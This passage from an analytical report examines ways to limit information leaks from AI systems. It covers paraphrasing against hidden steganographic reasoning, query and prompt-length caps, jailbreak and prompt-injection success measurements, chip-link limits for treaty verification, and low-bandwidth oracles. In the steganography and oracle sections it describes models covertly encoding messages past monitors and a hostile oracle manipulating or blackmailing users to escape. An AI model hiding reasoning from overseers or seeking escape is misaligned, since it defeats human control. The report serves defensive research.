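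The average brightness of a picture is harder to deal with, because a viewer must be able to tell a dark chart from a bright one. The system rounds it to one of eight levels, so brightness can carry at most 3 bits per picture. Unlike the measured results, this is a true upper bound, though only for that channel. A 256-bit key could still leak in 86 pictures.

For sound, the system removes frequencies that humans can't hear and components too quiet to notice. This reduced the accuracy of two test receivers from at least 99 per cent to between 51 and 53 per cent. But data can also be encoded as audible sound, and filtering that out would ruin speech and music.

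Metere proposes exempting media digitally signed by an approved program, such as a speech generator, and scrambling everything else. The defender then has to trust the program that made a recording but doesn't have to judge the recording's contents. An attacker who takes over an approved program can still get hidden data signed.

### A long computation, a large file and a single bit

The case for paraphrasing is strongest against long hidden computations. A model that reasons secretly over many passages has to carry intermediate results from one passage to the next, and the defender can reword the text at every step. At 3 hidden bits per kilobyte of text, carrying forward one kilobyte of secret notes would take about 2.7 megabytes. For this defense to work, the model must continue from the reworded text, since rewording only the monitor's copy would leave the hidden notes intact. A short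 computation is harder to prevent because its result may take up only a few bits.

For a large file, the margin is smaller than the figure of 2,700 terabytes suggests. If the service writes a terabyte a day and the weights stay valuable for two years, a thief needs about 11 bits per kilobyte to copy them in time, which is less than four times what the best schemes achieved in 2023. Paraphrasing could add useful delay to an upload cap, but the measurements are too uncertain to rely on paraphrasing alone to protect a busy service's weights. The paraphraser would also have to run on machines that the thief doesn't control.

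Paraphrasing can't stop an agent from leaking a single bit because, as Metere points out, the agent can always reveal one by choosing whether to send a message at all. The nationality signal in the loan summaries was a single bit, and it survived even aggressive rewording when the meaning carried it. A defender who applied the small message criterion to a yes-or-no secret would have to reject paraphrasing as a defence. The steganographic gap is more useful because it depends on how much the hidden content helps the receiver rather than on its size in bits. One bit that decides an important question can produce a large gap, so a defender who knows which question to test may detect a signal that rewording would not remove.

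## Limits on queries and prompt length

A defender can also limit what an attacker sends. A login page can allow only a fixed number of wrong passwords, a database can stop answering after a set number of queries, and an AI provider can cap each customer's requests or the length of each prompt. Some of these caps limit the attacker's chance of success whatever the attacker tries, while others only make success slower or more expensive.

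### Guessing a code

If a secret is equally likely to be any of N values and an attacker gets n tries, then:

chance of success ≤ n ÷ N

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so an attacker with 100 guesses succeeds at most one time in 10,000. A cleverer attacker does no better, because every value is equally likely.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover logging in to US government systems, require services to allow no more than 100 failed attempts in a row on one account. Such a limit is less effective for passwords, because people choose them badly. If 1 per cent of users pick one of the 100 most common passwords, an attacker who tries all 100 on every account will get into 1 per cent of them, however many passwords are possible. NIST therefore tells services to reject any password that an attacker is likely to guess before reaching the limit. It adds that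 a very long list of banned passwords brings little extra benefit, since the limit stops attackers before they get far down the list.

The bound depends on three conditions:

- **The number of possible secrets is known and doesn't shrink.** If the first four digits of a six-digit code leak, 100 tries are enough to find the rest.
- **The attacker can't reset the counter.** Many services clear the count after a successful login. If the owner logs in once a day, an attacker could make 99 guesses between logins and work through every four-digit PIN in just over 100 days. A six-digit code would take almost 28 years.
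- **The attacker has no copy to test guesses against.** Services store passwords in scrambled form, and a thief who steals that file can test guesses on another computer with no counter. At 10,000 guesses a second, a million codes take 100 seconds.

Even when all three hold, the bound applies to each account separately. Someone who tries 100 codes on each of 10,000 accounts can expect to get into one of them.

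### Privacy budgets

A database can reveal a secret through truthful answers to harmless questions. If a hospital discloses how many of its patients have diabetes, and then how many have it when one named patient is excluded, anyone can subtract the second number from the first to learn whether that patient has diabetes.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits this kind of leak. A way of answering questions is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is a number the defender chooses. A smaller ε gives more privacy. Defenders usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise to each answer.

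Each further answer can change the probabilities by up to another factor of e^ε, so k answers can change them by a factor of at most e^(kε). This holds even if the attacker chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's records and thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person is in the database. The table shows how confident the attacker can become if each answer adds 0.1 to the privacy loss.

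| Answers | Total ε | Attacker's confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% |

A privacy budget caps the total privacy loss across all questions. Once the budget is used up, the system has to stop answering. A system can answer more questions if each gets a smaller share of the budget from the start, but each answer then needs more noise. For a simple count, the standard method makes each answer wrong by about 1/ε people on average, where ε is the amount of budget spent on that question. If a total budget of 1 is split evenly, each answer is off by about 10 people with ten questions and by about 1,000 people with 1,000 questions. An error of 1,000 hardly matters in a national census, but it makes the answers worthless for a hospital with 800 patients.

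No system can keep answering questions accurately forever without revealing the data it protects. If the noise stays the same size, an attacker can average it out by repeating the question, as on a noisy covert channel. A system could refuse repeats, but Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that accurate enough answers to enough different questions reveal almost the whole database. Better accounting makes a privacy budget last longer, but the budget still runs out. If 1,000 answers each have a privacy loss of 0.01, simple addition gives a total of 10, while a later theorem gives about 1.8 if the defender accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails.

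The conditions are similar to those for passwords. Everyone who might share answers must draw on the same budget, nobody may refill it, and the original records must be inaccessible. A budget of 1 that refills daily adds up to 365 over a year, which provides no protection.

An AI developer can meet these conditions by using the whole budget during training. The developer adds noise while the model learns, so the finished model depends very little on any single record. Customers can then ask it as many questions as they like without further loss of privacy, because the answers depend on the records only through the model.

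Differential privacy protects the people in the training data but not the model's abilities. It hides only what depends on a single record, and the abilities a competitor would want to copy come from many records.

### Copying a model through its public interface

Distillation is training one model on the answers of a stronger one. It doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distill them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, attributing more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

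An upload cap that protects the weights would not have stopped this. Even if each answer ran to 5,000 tokens, or about 10 kilobytes, 16 million answers would total 160 gigabytes, less than a sixth of the size of a one-terabyte model.

Limits on each account work somewhat better, though they meet none of the conditions for the guessing bound. Copying has no equivalent of N, the number of possible secrets, because it can partly succeed. Each answer may improve the copy a little, and DeepSeek apparently thought 150,000 exchanges worth collecting. The target can also change during an attack. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

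The query count is also easy to reset by opening a new account. Anthropic describes resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Once a laboratory has the answers, it can train on them as often as it likes, even if its queries are later limited.

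A cap on each account would still have forced the laboratories to use more accounts or take longer. Moonshot AI used hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. With a lifetime cap of 100 exchanges per account, collecting 16 million would take 160,000 accounts instead of 24,000. With a daily cap of 50, 20,000 accounts would need 16 days to collect 16 million exchanges, and with a daily cap of five they would need 160 days. But a programmer working with an AI agent can easily make 50 requests in an hour, so daily caps that low would drive away legitimate customers.

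A provider can make a moderate cap more effective by making accounts harder to obtain or easier to link. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most. It also built tools to detect accounts that act together. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. A provider that can link a thousand accounts to one customer can apply a single limit to their combined use.

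A provider can also make the answers less useful to a copier. According to Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, Fable 5 redirects requests to a weaker model when they look like distillation. If the detector recognises a copier's requests, the copier can collect as many answers as before but will learn less from them. Honest customers get worse answers when the detector flags their requests by mistake.

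### How long misuse safeguards last

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and often use other models to monitor for harmful conversations. A jailbreak is a way of getting past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on many requests, so an attacker who has found one doesn't have to find a new jailbreak for each request.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems that were released six months apart and had safeguards against biological misuse. The experts defeated the first system's safeguards in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second system's safeguards took them more than seven hours and required a new technique. This is a large improvement, but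 the institute had by then found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

Results from 2026 are similar. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, and the institute expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

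These times don't predict how long a criminal would need, because the GPT-5.6 testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, and they saw at once which attempts it had flagged. Real attackers have none of this information, risk losing their accounts, and are mostly less skilled. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured safeguards by the cost of defeating them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be defeated for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. One of the GPT-5.6 models therefore passed such a test in the same month that OpenAI disclosed the institute's jailbreaks. Passing shows only that a safeguard held against a particular budget and level of access.

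However, only the first attacker may have to put in the effort of finding a jailbreak, because once it is public, a beginner can use it in minutes. A draft scale from Anthropic for rating the severity of jailbreaks therefore scores how hard a technique is to find separately from how hard it is to use. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find gets the lowest score for discoverability, and one that is already public gets the highest.

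The protection gained from making jailbreaks slow to find depends on how quickly the developer responds. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to find each new jailbreak, and the developer needs three days to notice and fix it. An attacker who starts again after every fix has a working jailbreak about 91 per cent of the time. If the developer needs only one hour, that falls to about 12 per cent. If fixes still take three days but each search takes 70 hours, the attacker has a working jailbreak about half the time.

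Limiting queries can slow an attacker's search for a prompt that works. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which a model refused a request, then complied after the lab's team sent it thousands of automated prompts. An attack that needs 5,000 prompts takes 50 days on one account limited to 100 a day, but less time with more accounts. Providers can also count failed attempts instead of all requests. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help and may ban them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its newer safeguards refuse a wider range of hacking requests from higher-risk accounts and look for abuse across several conversations from the same account.

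A limit on queries resembles a limit on wrong passwords. A random guess at a six-digit code has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. But nobody can calculate the chance that the next prompt will defeat a safeguard, so developers have to estimate it from attacks they already have.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives such an estimate for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Within 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time, down from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6 per cent, and at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 45 per cent of the time. The true figure for these attacks is probably lower than 45 per cent, because some scenarios may resist every attempt. It could be much higher for an attacker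 who learns from each failure or uses a technique the test didn't include. An account limit doesn't count these attempts, because the attacker doesn't need an account to put text on a web page.

### Prompt length

In 2024, Anthropic found that some safety training only increased the prompt length needed to make a model fail. It also found that a shorter limit on prompts prevented the failure but made the model less useful.

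A limit on queries only slows an attacker, but a cap on prompt length eliminates any failure that needs a longer prompt, no matter how many accounts the attacker has or how long they keep trying. However, the minimum length a failure needs comes from experiments, and a later technique might work with a shorter prompt. The cap also has no effect on failures that short prompts can cause. Even 100 tokens allow far more possible prompts than anybody could test, so a length cap can't supply the N that the guessing bound needs.

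The cap on prompt length has to cover everything the model reads at once, including earlier messages, attached files and web search results. A cap of a page or two would rule out much of the work people use a general-purpose assistant for, such as reading a whole contract or thousands of lines of code. A company that uses a model only to answer short questions from customers would lose very little from a cap that short, and should probably adopt one.

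### Bounds and prices

Password limits and privacy budgets bound an attacker's success because the defender knows the most each attempt or answer can reveal and can count every one. Account quotas and jailbreak safeguards only increase the effort an attacker needs to succeed. A cap on prompt length bounds only those failures that require long prompts.

Providers can make attacks much harder still by giving the most dangerous abilities only to customers whose identity they have checked. In OpenAI's tests, Astra had to write code proving that a software flaw was exploitable. It completed 2.4 per cent of these tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent with the access OpenAI gives to vetted security teams. An attacker who opens 20,000 ordinary accounts would still have to pass the vetting under false pretences, steal a vetted customer's account or defeat the ordinary safeguards to use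 those abilities.

Making a model expensive to attack also stops mattering once the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer can't fix copies already downloaded. Safeguards on a closed model may therefore delay the spread of a new hacking ability by only a few months, a gap the institute calls an "adaptation buffer".

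## Limits on links between AI chips and out of data centres

Suppose two countries agree to keep running their existing AI models but not to train larger ones. Each owns the machines it could use to break the agreement, and each wants evidence that the other is complying. But neither will let foreign inspectors read its code, model weights or customers' data. One proposal is to limit the links between chips so that they can exchange data fast enough to run models but too slowly for large training runs.

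### Slow links between pods

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the basic arrangement, in which a fixed pod of AI chips has fast links between its chips and severely limited links to anything outside. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart worked out how to add such limits to existing data centres. They did this work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

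In ordinary large-scale training, many pods each hold a copy of the model and process different text. After every step, they combine their gradients, which are the corrections each pod has calculated for all the model's parameters. A pod that serves customers only has to receive prompts and send answers, without waiting for other pods.

The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates for pods of 128 chips running or training Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters.

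| Traffic in each direction | Data per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB |
| Low-communication training | 13 MB |
| Suggested limit | 125 KB |
| Running the model, at most | 85 KB |

The figure for low-communication training is based on pods exchanging a hundredth of the data, a hundredth as often. A limit of 125 KB (a million bits) per second would still make such training about 100 times slower. An operator could instead give each pod different layers of one model. Scher and Thiergart calculate that even with hundredfold compression, this would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama.

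An upload cap has to be much stricter to prevent theft than to make training over the same link impractical. If sending a file as large as the weights takes ten hours, a thief has the model the same day, but a training run that needs 10,000 exchanges of that size would spend more than 11 years on them.

The limit also hinders legitimate work. Loading Llama onto a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that allows full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Cameras and visiting inspectors would check the switch's position.

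The limit doesn't stop a pod from training a model by itself. MIRI's draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 calculations. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 128 H100 chips would reach that total in about seven and a half months without exchanging data with another pod. Pods therefore have to be small enough for the agreement's threshold.

### Counting traffic without reading it

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a small working version for MIRI's technical governance team. Their procedure has three steps:

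1. The inspector proposes a limit, and the operator can ask for a higher one by showing that its normal work needs it.
2. The operator installs the inspector's monitoring program on every machine. The program counts the bytes and packets that cross each link and sends the totals to a database. The operator also attests that the counts cover every link and that nobody has altered them, ideally with security hardware to back this up.
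3. The inspector checks the counts against two thresholds, a sustained rate of 1 MB per second and a total of 2 GB in an hour.

The hourly total is the stricter test for steady traffic, because it allows an average of only 0.56 MB per second. It also helps with short bursts, which the monitor can miss because it takes a reading only every 15 seconds. A hard cap on the link wouldn't depend on the readings.

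Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this on two machines with two chips each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the machines, while answering text prompts averaged about 10 KB per second. Generating images produced peaks of 700 KB per second, below their threshold but above the 125 KB per second that Scher and Thiergart suggested. A data centre that serves images would need a looser limit or extra supervision.

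The counts reveal little about the operator's business, but the operator controls the machines that produce them, which is why Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable". An agreement between rival states would need measuring equipment that the operator can't secretly alter, as well as inspections of the cables and switches. The test also used only four chips, far fewer than a real data centre, where some legitimate work may produce much more traffic.

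### Training with less communication

The main threat to interconnect limits is that training may come to need much less bandwidth. In DiLoCo, the best-known method for reducing it, each group of chips trains separately for many steps before the groups combine their changes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo with one exchange every 500 steps, which cut the traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Their monitor still detected the training, because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB per second. The average rate would also have exceeded the threshold. The original run must have lasted about 80 minutes, and 100 GB over that time is about 20 MB per second, 20 times the threshold.

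Researchers have since reduced communication further. In 2025, *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* reported up to 16 times less communication than DiLoCo. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) describes a Google method that lowered the bandwidth needed across eight simulated data centres from 198 to 0.84 billion bits per second, a factor of about 240. Google also used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. In the accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the method matched the quality of ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

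In the largest demonstration, *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, with up to 20 groups of chips contributing to each round. The groups compressed their updates more than 146-fold and exchanged them every 30 steps. The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained on nearly twice as much text.

Together, Covenant's two reductions cut traffic by a factor of about 4,400, which is still within the 10,000 that Scher and Thiergart had allowed for. Each compressed update took up about 2 GB, so sending one at a million bits per second would take 4.4 hours. Covenant's groups, most of them with eight chips, spent 20 minutes computing between exchanges. A pod of 128 similar chips could do the same work in little more than a minute and would then spend over 99 per cent of its time waiting. (Lidin and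 colleagues report upload speeds of 110 million bits per second and exchanges lasting 70 seconds. Those figures don't fit together, since 2 GB takes about 145 seconds at that speed, so the links may have been faster than stated.)

A sixteenfold gain on top of Covenant's would exceed Scher and Thiergart's allowance, although such gains often overlap. They think it unlikely that low-communication training will ever need as little traffic as running a model, but they expect that the limit will have to change as methods improve. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that working around such constraints would take at least a year, if it is possible at all. The guess doesn't apply if AI systems are rapidly inventing new training methods.

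Low-communication training also wastes computing power. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), about a third is lost in going from one group of chips to eight. The largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing power than the largest conventional ones, though the amount they used was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. The gap is only modest reassurance about what a state could do, because Epoch AI attributes it mainly to volunteers' difficulty in gathering enough chips.

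Other researchers are more pessimistic about limiting bandwidth. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that the usefulness of networking restrictions is "increasingly questionable". In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman modelled an operator who hides chips at many small sites and connects them over ordinary internet lines. He concluded that capping those lines would fail, because there are too many internet customers to check and faster connections cost little compared with the chips.

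Bandwidth matters in Rahman's model, where cutting each site's connection from 100 million to 10 million bits per second made the hardware for one large run about 90 times as expensive. But such a cut would be hard to enforce on sites that nobody has found. Sarbakysh and Moskvin reply that they propose much lower limits, on chips that inspectors already know about.

MIRI has turned to other measures for hidden chips. Its draft agreement required owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, and counted machines as one cluster if the links between them exceeded 25 billion bits per second. This left a gap, because owners could connect smaller clusters over slower links without registering them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes also limiting each cluster's total memory. It estimates that this would nearly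 double the cost of evasion and require five times as many sites, and therefore more staff who might report the operation.

Reinforcement learning is a harder case even in a known data centre. The model generates many attempts at a task, and the developer trains it on the scores, so most of the traffic looks like ordinary use. Epoch AI describes one project in which generating the attempts took four times as much computing power as the training. The limit would still slow the delivery of updated weights to the pods, except when the switch for loading models is open. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a server trusted by the inspector check all weights before they enter. They leave open whether the limits would stop reinforcement learning, or methods that train only a small adapter.

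### Side channels in an untrusted data centre

Counting the traffic on a cable misses data that travels some other way, so an operator could bypass a bandwidth limit by hiding a transmitter in a server. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines how far inspectors could reduce such traffic.

The main purpose of limiting these links is to support network taps, which capture or fingerprint the data passing through a cable so that inspectors can check it later. nacicankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out that traffic with the outside world crosses every level of a data centre's network, but much of the traffic between machines can stay at lower levels, where a tap higher up would miss it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* adds a gateway to erase signals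 hidden in the timing or physical form of traffic on those links. Both the taps and the gateway fail if data can bypass the cable.

The possible routes include radio waves, hidden optical fibre, power cables, and sound in air, metal or cooling water. Ordinary walls are not enough to block them. In published experiments, radio signals carried 100,000 bits per second through 15 centimetres of concrete, and sound carried 17 million bits per second through a steel block.

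The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the capacity of such a route:

C = W log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second. W is the width of the band of frequencies that gets through, in hertz (cycles per second). S and N are the power of the signal and the power of the noise at the receiver. This form assumes that signal and noise are spread evenly across the band.

Suppose a filter on a power cable leaves a band 10,000 hertz wide. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the cable can carry about 66,600 bits per second. If the two are equally strong, it can carry 10,000 bits per second, and if the noise is 100 times as strong as the signal, about 144. More noise would lower the capacity further but never to zero.

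MIRI's design affects bandwidth (W), received signal power (S) and noise (N). Filters on power cables lower W by blocking high frequencies. Metal enclosures lower S by weakening radio signals, and letting the cooling water fall through air into a tank lowers it by breaking the path for sound. A hidden transmitter must also keep its signal weak to avoid detection by sensors, which lowers S further. Jammers raise N with noise that the operator can't predict. The sensors still work during jamming because inspectors know what noise they are generating and can subtract it.

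Limiting a band one billion hertz wide to 1,000 bits per second requires noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. MIRI considers this achievable. Some enclosures already weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, although openings for air, power and cables make this harder to achieve around AI hardware.

MIRI estimates that these defences could limit hidden traffic into and out of a rack or pod to a few thousand bits per second. The equipment would cost roughly $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, less than 0.5% of the racks' price. MIRI reached this judgement after three weeks of research, and recommends that countries build a prototype and try to defeat it before relying on the design.

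### What a few kilobits per second can carry

The table assumes a leak of 5,000 bits per second.

| Data | Size | Time to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.05 seconds |
| Short command | 1 KB | 1.6 seconds |
| One compressed training update, as in Covenant | 2 GB | 37 days |
| Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | 70 GB | 3.5 years |

The bandwidth limit is therefore strong protection against moving weights and training across pods, but it does not stop anyone from sending a key or a command that tells hidden software to start or stop.

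Even with a limit of 5,000 bits per second, an operator could run an undeclared model inside one pod and get its answers out. At two bytes per token, that rate can carry about 27 million tokens of text a day. Splitting the model between pods would be much harder, since the internal values for a single token of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 52 seconds to pass from one pod to the next. MIRI would add other defences, such as periodically wiping the machines' memory. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* likewise combines air-gapping with other measures, such as repeating some of the computations on trusted machines.

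Leaks from separate pods and cables also add up. At 5,000 bits per second each, 100 pods could send out the 70 GB of weights in 13 days. MIRI's example has 64 power cables for each group of eight racks. If each cable leaked 50 bits per second, the cables alone would leak 3,200 bits per second per group.

The estimate also depends on inspectors covering every physical path. MIRI argues that the number of independent paths is finite and that defences can cover them all, but calls this a strong claim and invites others to find gaps in its list. The shielding must also stay intact even though the enclosures need doors for maintenance, so MIRI assumes guards, tamper-evident equipment and unannounced inspections.

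Inspecting a random sample of racks may miss hidden hardware if only a few racks contain it. If a fraction p of the racks contain hidden hardware and inspectors examine n racks perfectly, the chance of finding at least one that contains it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If one rack in 100 contains hidden hardware, dismantling ten gives about a 10 per cent chance, and a 95 per cent chance requires dismantling about 300. MIRI estimates that dismantling or destroying ten racks would cost tens of millions of dollars.

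MIRI argues that even a modest chance of discovery deters an operator who would lose everything if caught once. The argument doesn't apply to a government that has decided to leave the agreement. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that such a government could restore the fast links simply by changing the networking equipment.

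## Restricting an AI system to short answers

A defender can also limit what an AI system tells its own users. A hostile system's answers could do harm by misleading or persuading users, even without a stolen file or hidden message. Some researchers have therefore proposed letting a system that might be hostile say very little.

The proposal comes from work on oracles, AI systems that can affect the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control an oracle and found considerable problems even with this narrow design. An oracle could trick, bribe or blackmail its users into giving it more control, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom for the view that isolating a misaligned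 AI as an oracle offers little guarantee of safety.

### A list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, values escape above everything else, and has at least one possible output that would lead to its escape. Such an oracle will choose that output if it can. Their low-bandwidth oracle is unable to choose it because it has to pick its answer from a list that people wrote in advance.

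If an AI system can only choose from a list of k options, its answer carries at most log₂(k) bits. For example, if a foundation asks which of 16 research projects it should fund, the answer carries at most log₂(16) = 4 bits, as much as four yes-or-no answers. The system can't add an argument, an offer or a threat to its choice.

The four-bit limit holds only if the oracle must give one of the 16 answers at a fixed time. A refusal would be a 17th option. An oracle that could answer in any of 60 distinguishable seconds would have 960 possible signals, or almost ten bits.

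The list of permitted answers must not contain any that could lead to escape. People can check every answer, or they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. A length limit allows many more answers, but it depends on that estimate being right. There are about 200 trillion possible ten-character messages using only letters and spaces, far too many to check.

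The reward must also be episodic, meaning that the oracle optimizes only for its score on the current answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. In the funding example, the foundation could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The developer controls the score, but would still need evidence that training had produced a system that optimizes for nothing beyond it.

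Using several oracles can undo the protection. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a ten-bit reply. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. But nobody has checked all 1,024 combinations, so each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider splitting the question safe only if people can verify the first half of the answer, reward the oracle that gave it and shut that oracle down before asking for the second half.

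*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) suggests studying the problem with chess programs that advise weaker players. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so advice on one move carries about five bits and advice on 40 moves about 200. If players did best by always ignoring an adviser that might be misleading them, that would count against the oracle approach. The paper describes the approach as only moderately promising and predicts that it will work for a short time at best.

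An oracle can also make a prediction come true by announcing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated companies whose profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the oracle's prediction. If a company would have made 6 without a prediction, predicting 6 raises its profit to 7.8. Predicting 10.5 raises it to 10.5, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy would do best to predict that. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anybody hears it.

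(They used the simulation to test another design, the counterfactual oracle, which earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. It has no reason to manipulate its readers, so its answers can be long.)

### From few bits to little harm

A four-bit answer lets an oracle select among 16 outcomes, but the number of bits doesn't limit how bad the worst outcome is. A yes-or-no answer about whether a new drug is safe for general use carries one bit, and a false "yes" could kill thousands of people.

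The number of bits does limit how much worse than chance the oracle can be. Suppose the foundation instead rolled a 16-sided die and acted on the result just as it would act on the oracle's answer. The oracle can make any outcome at most 16 times as likely as the die would. In general, a b-bit answer can raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 2^b compared with a random answer. The same factor limits how much a b-bit leak can improve an attacker's chance of guessing a secret.

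If a random choice from the list of 16 projects has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, a hostile oracle can raise this to at most 16 in a billion. But if one of the projects is certain to cause a disaster, a hostile oracle can pick it every time, whereas a random choice would pick it one time in 16. A short list therefore gives strong protection only if a random choice from it would already be very safe. Over ten linked choices, the factor of 16 grows to about a trillion.

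In simple cases, learning one bit gives somebody one bit of control. Suppose a lamp lights only if a switch matches a hidden coin toss. Seeing the coin takes the person at the switch from no control over the lamp to complete control.

Learning b bits of information can give somebody more than b extra bits of control, as passwords show. Suppose a machine accepts a million-bit command only from somebody who enters a random 50-bit password. Somebody who guesses gets an average of about a billionth of a bit through per attempt, while somebody who knows the password gets all million bits through. Learning 50 bits therefore adds almost a million bits of control.

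A theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004 seems at first to rule this out. It measures control by how much an action reduces uncertainty about the final state of the world:

reduction in uncertainty ≤ best reduction without information + bits of information used

However, the "best reduction without information" is the largest that an uninformed action could achieve across all possible starting situations. In some of these, the password happens to be the one the person always enters, so the theorem is consistent with the password example. The theorem is also about uncertainty, and a very predictable outcome can be very bad.

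A password is powerful only if somebody has already built the machine it unlocks and the person who learns it knows what to do with it. This partly supports the objection that locks are artificial and most of the world doesn't work like one. But people have built many such machines, and scientific knowledge can work in a similar way. Picking one of about 100 chemical elements takes less than seven bits. Knowing that iron is a good catalyst for making ammonia helped industry produce huge amounts of fertiliser and explosives, though the fact would have been useless to somebody without chemistry or factories.

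### Ten yes-or-no questions

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* measured how much a strong AI model can help a weaker one that already knows a lot. The purpose was to compress answers so that developers could lower their upload caps. The method has four steps:

1. Claude Haiku, a small model, tries to solve a problem.
2. Haiku writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution.
3. Claude Opus, a stronger model, answers them.
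4. Haiku uses the answers to revise its solution.

A copy of Haiku inside the strong model's data centre can work out what the questions will be, so only the ten answers have to leave. By comparison, Opus's full answer to a competition mathematics problem averages about 18,000 bits.

The researchers looked at problems that Opus had solved and Haiku had not. After the ten answers, Haiku solved 23 to 72 per cent of them on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. In a control experiment, Haiku answered its own questions.

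| Test | Difficulty | Problems | Solved after Haiku's own answers | Solved after Opus's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Easier | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Algebra | Easier | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| Geometry | Easier | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Number theory | Easier | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Multiple-choice science | Easier | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition mathematics | Harder | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
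| Programming | Harder | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Harder | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

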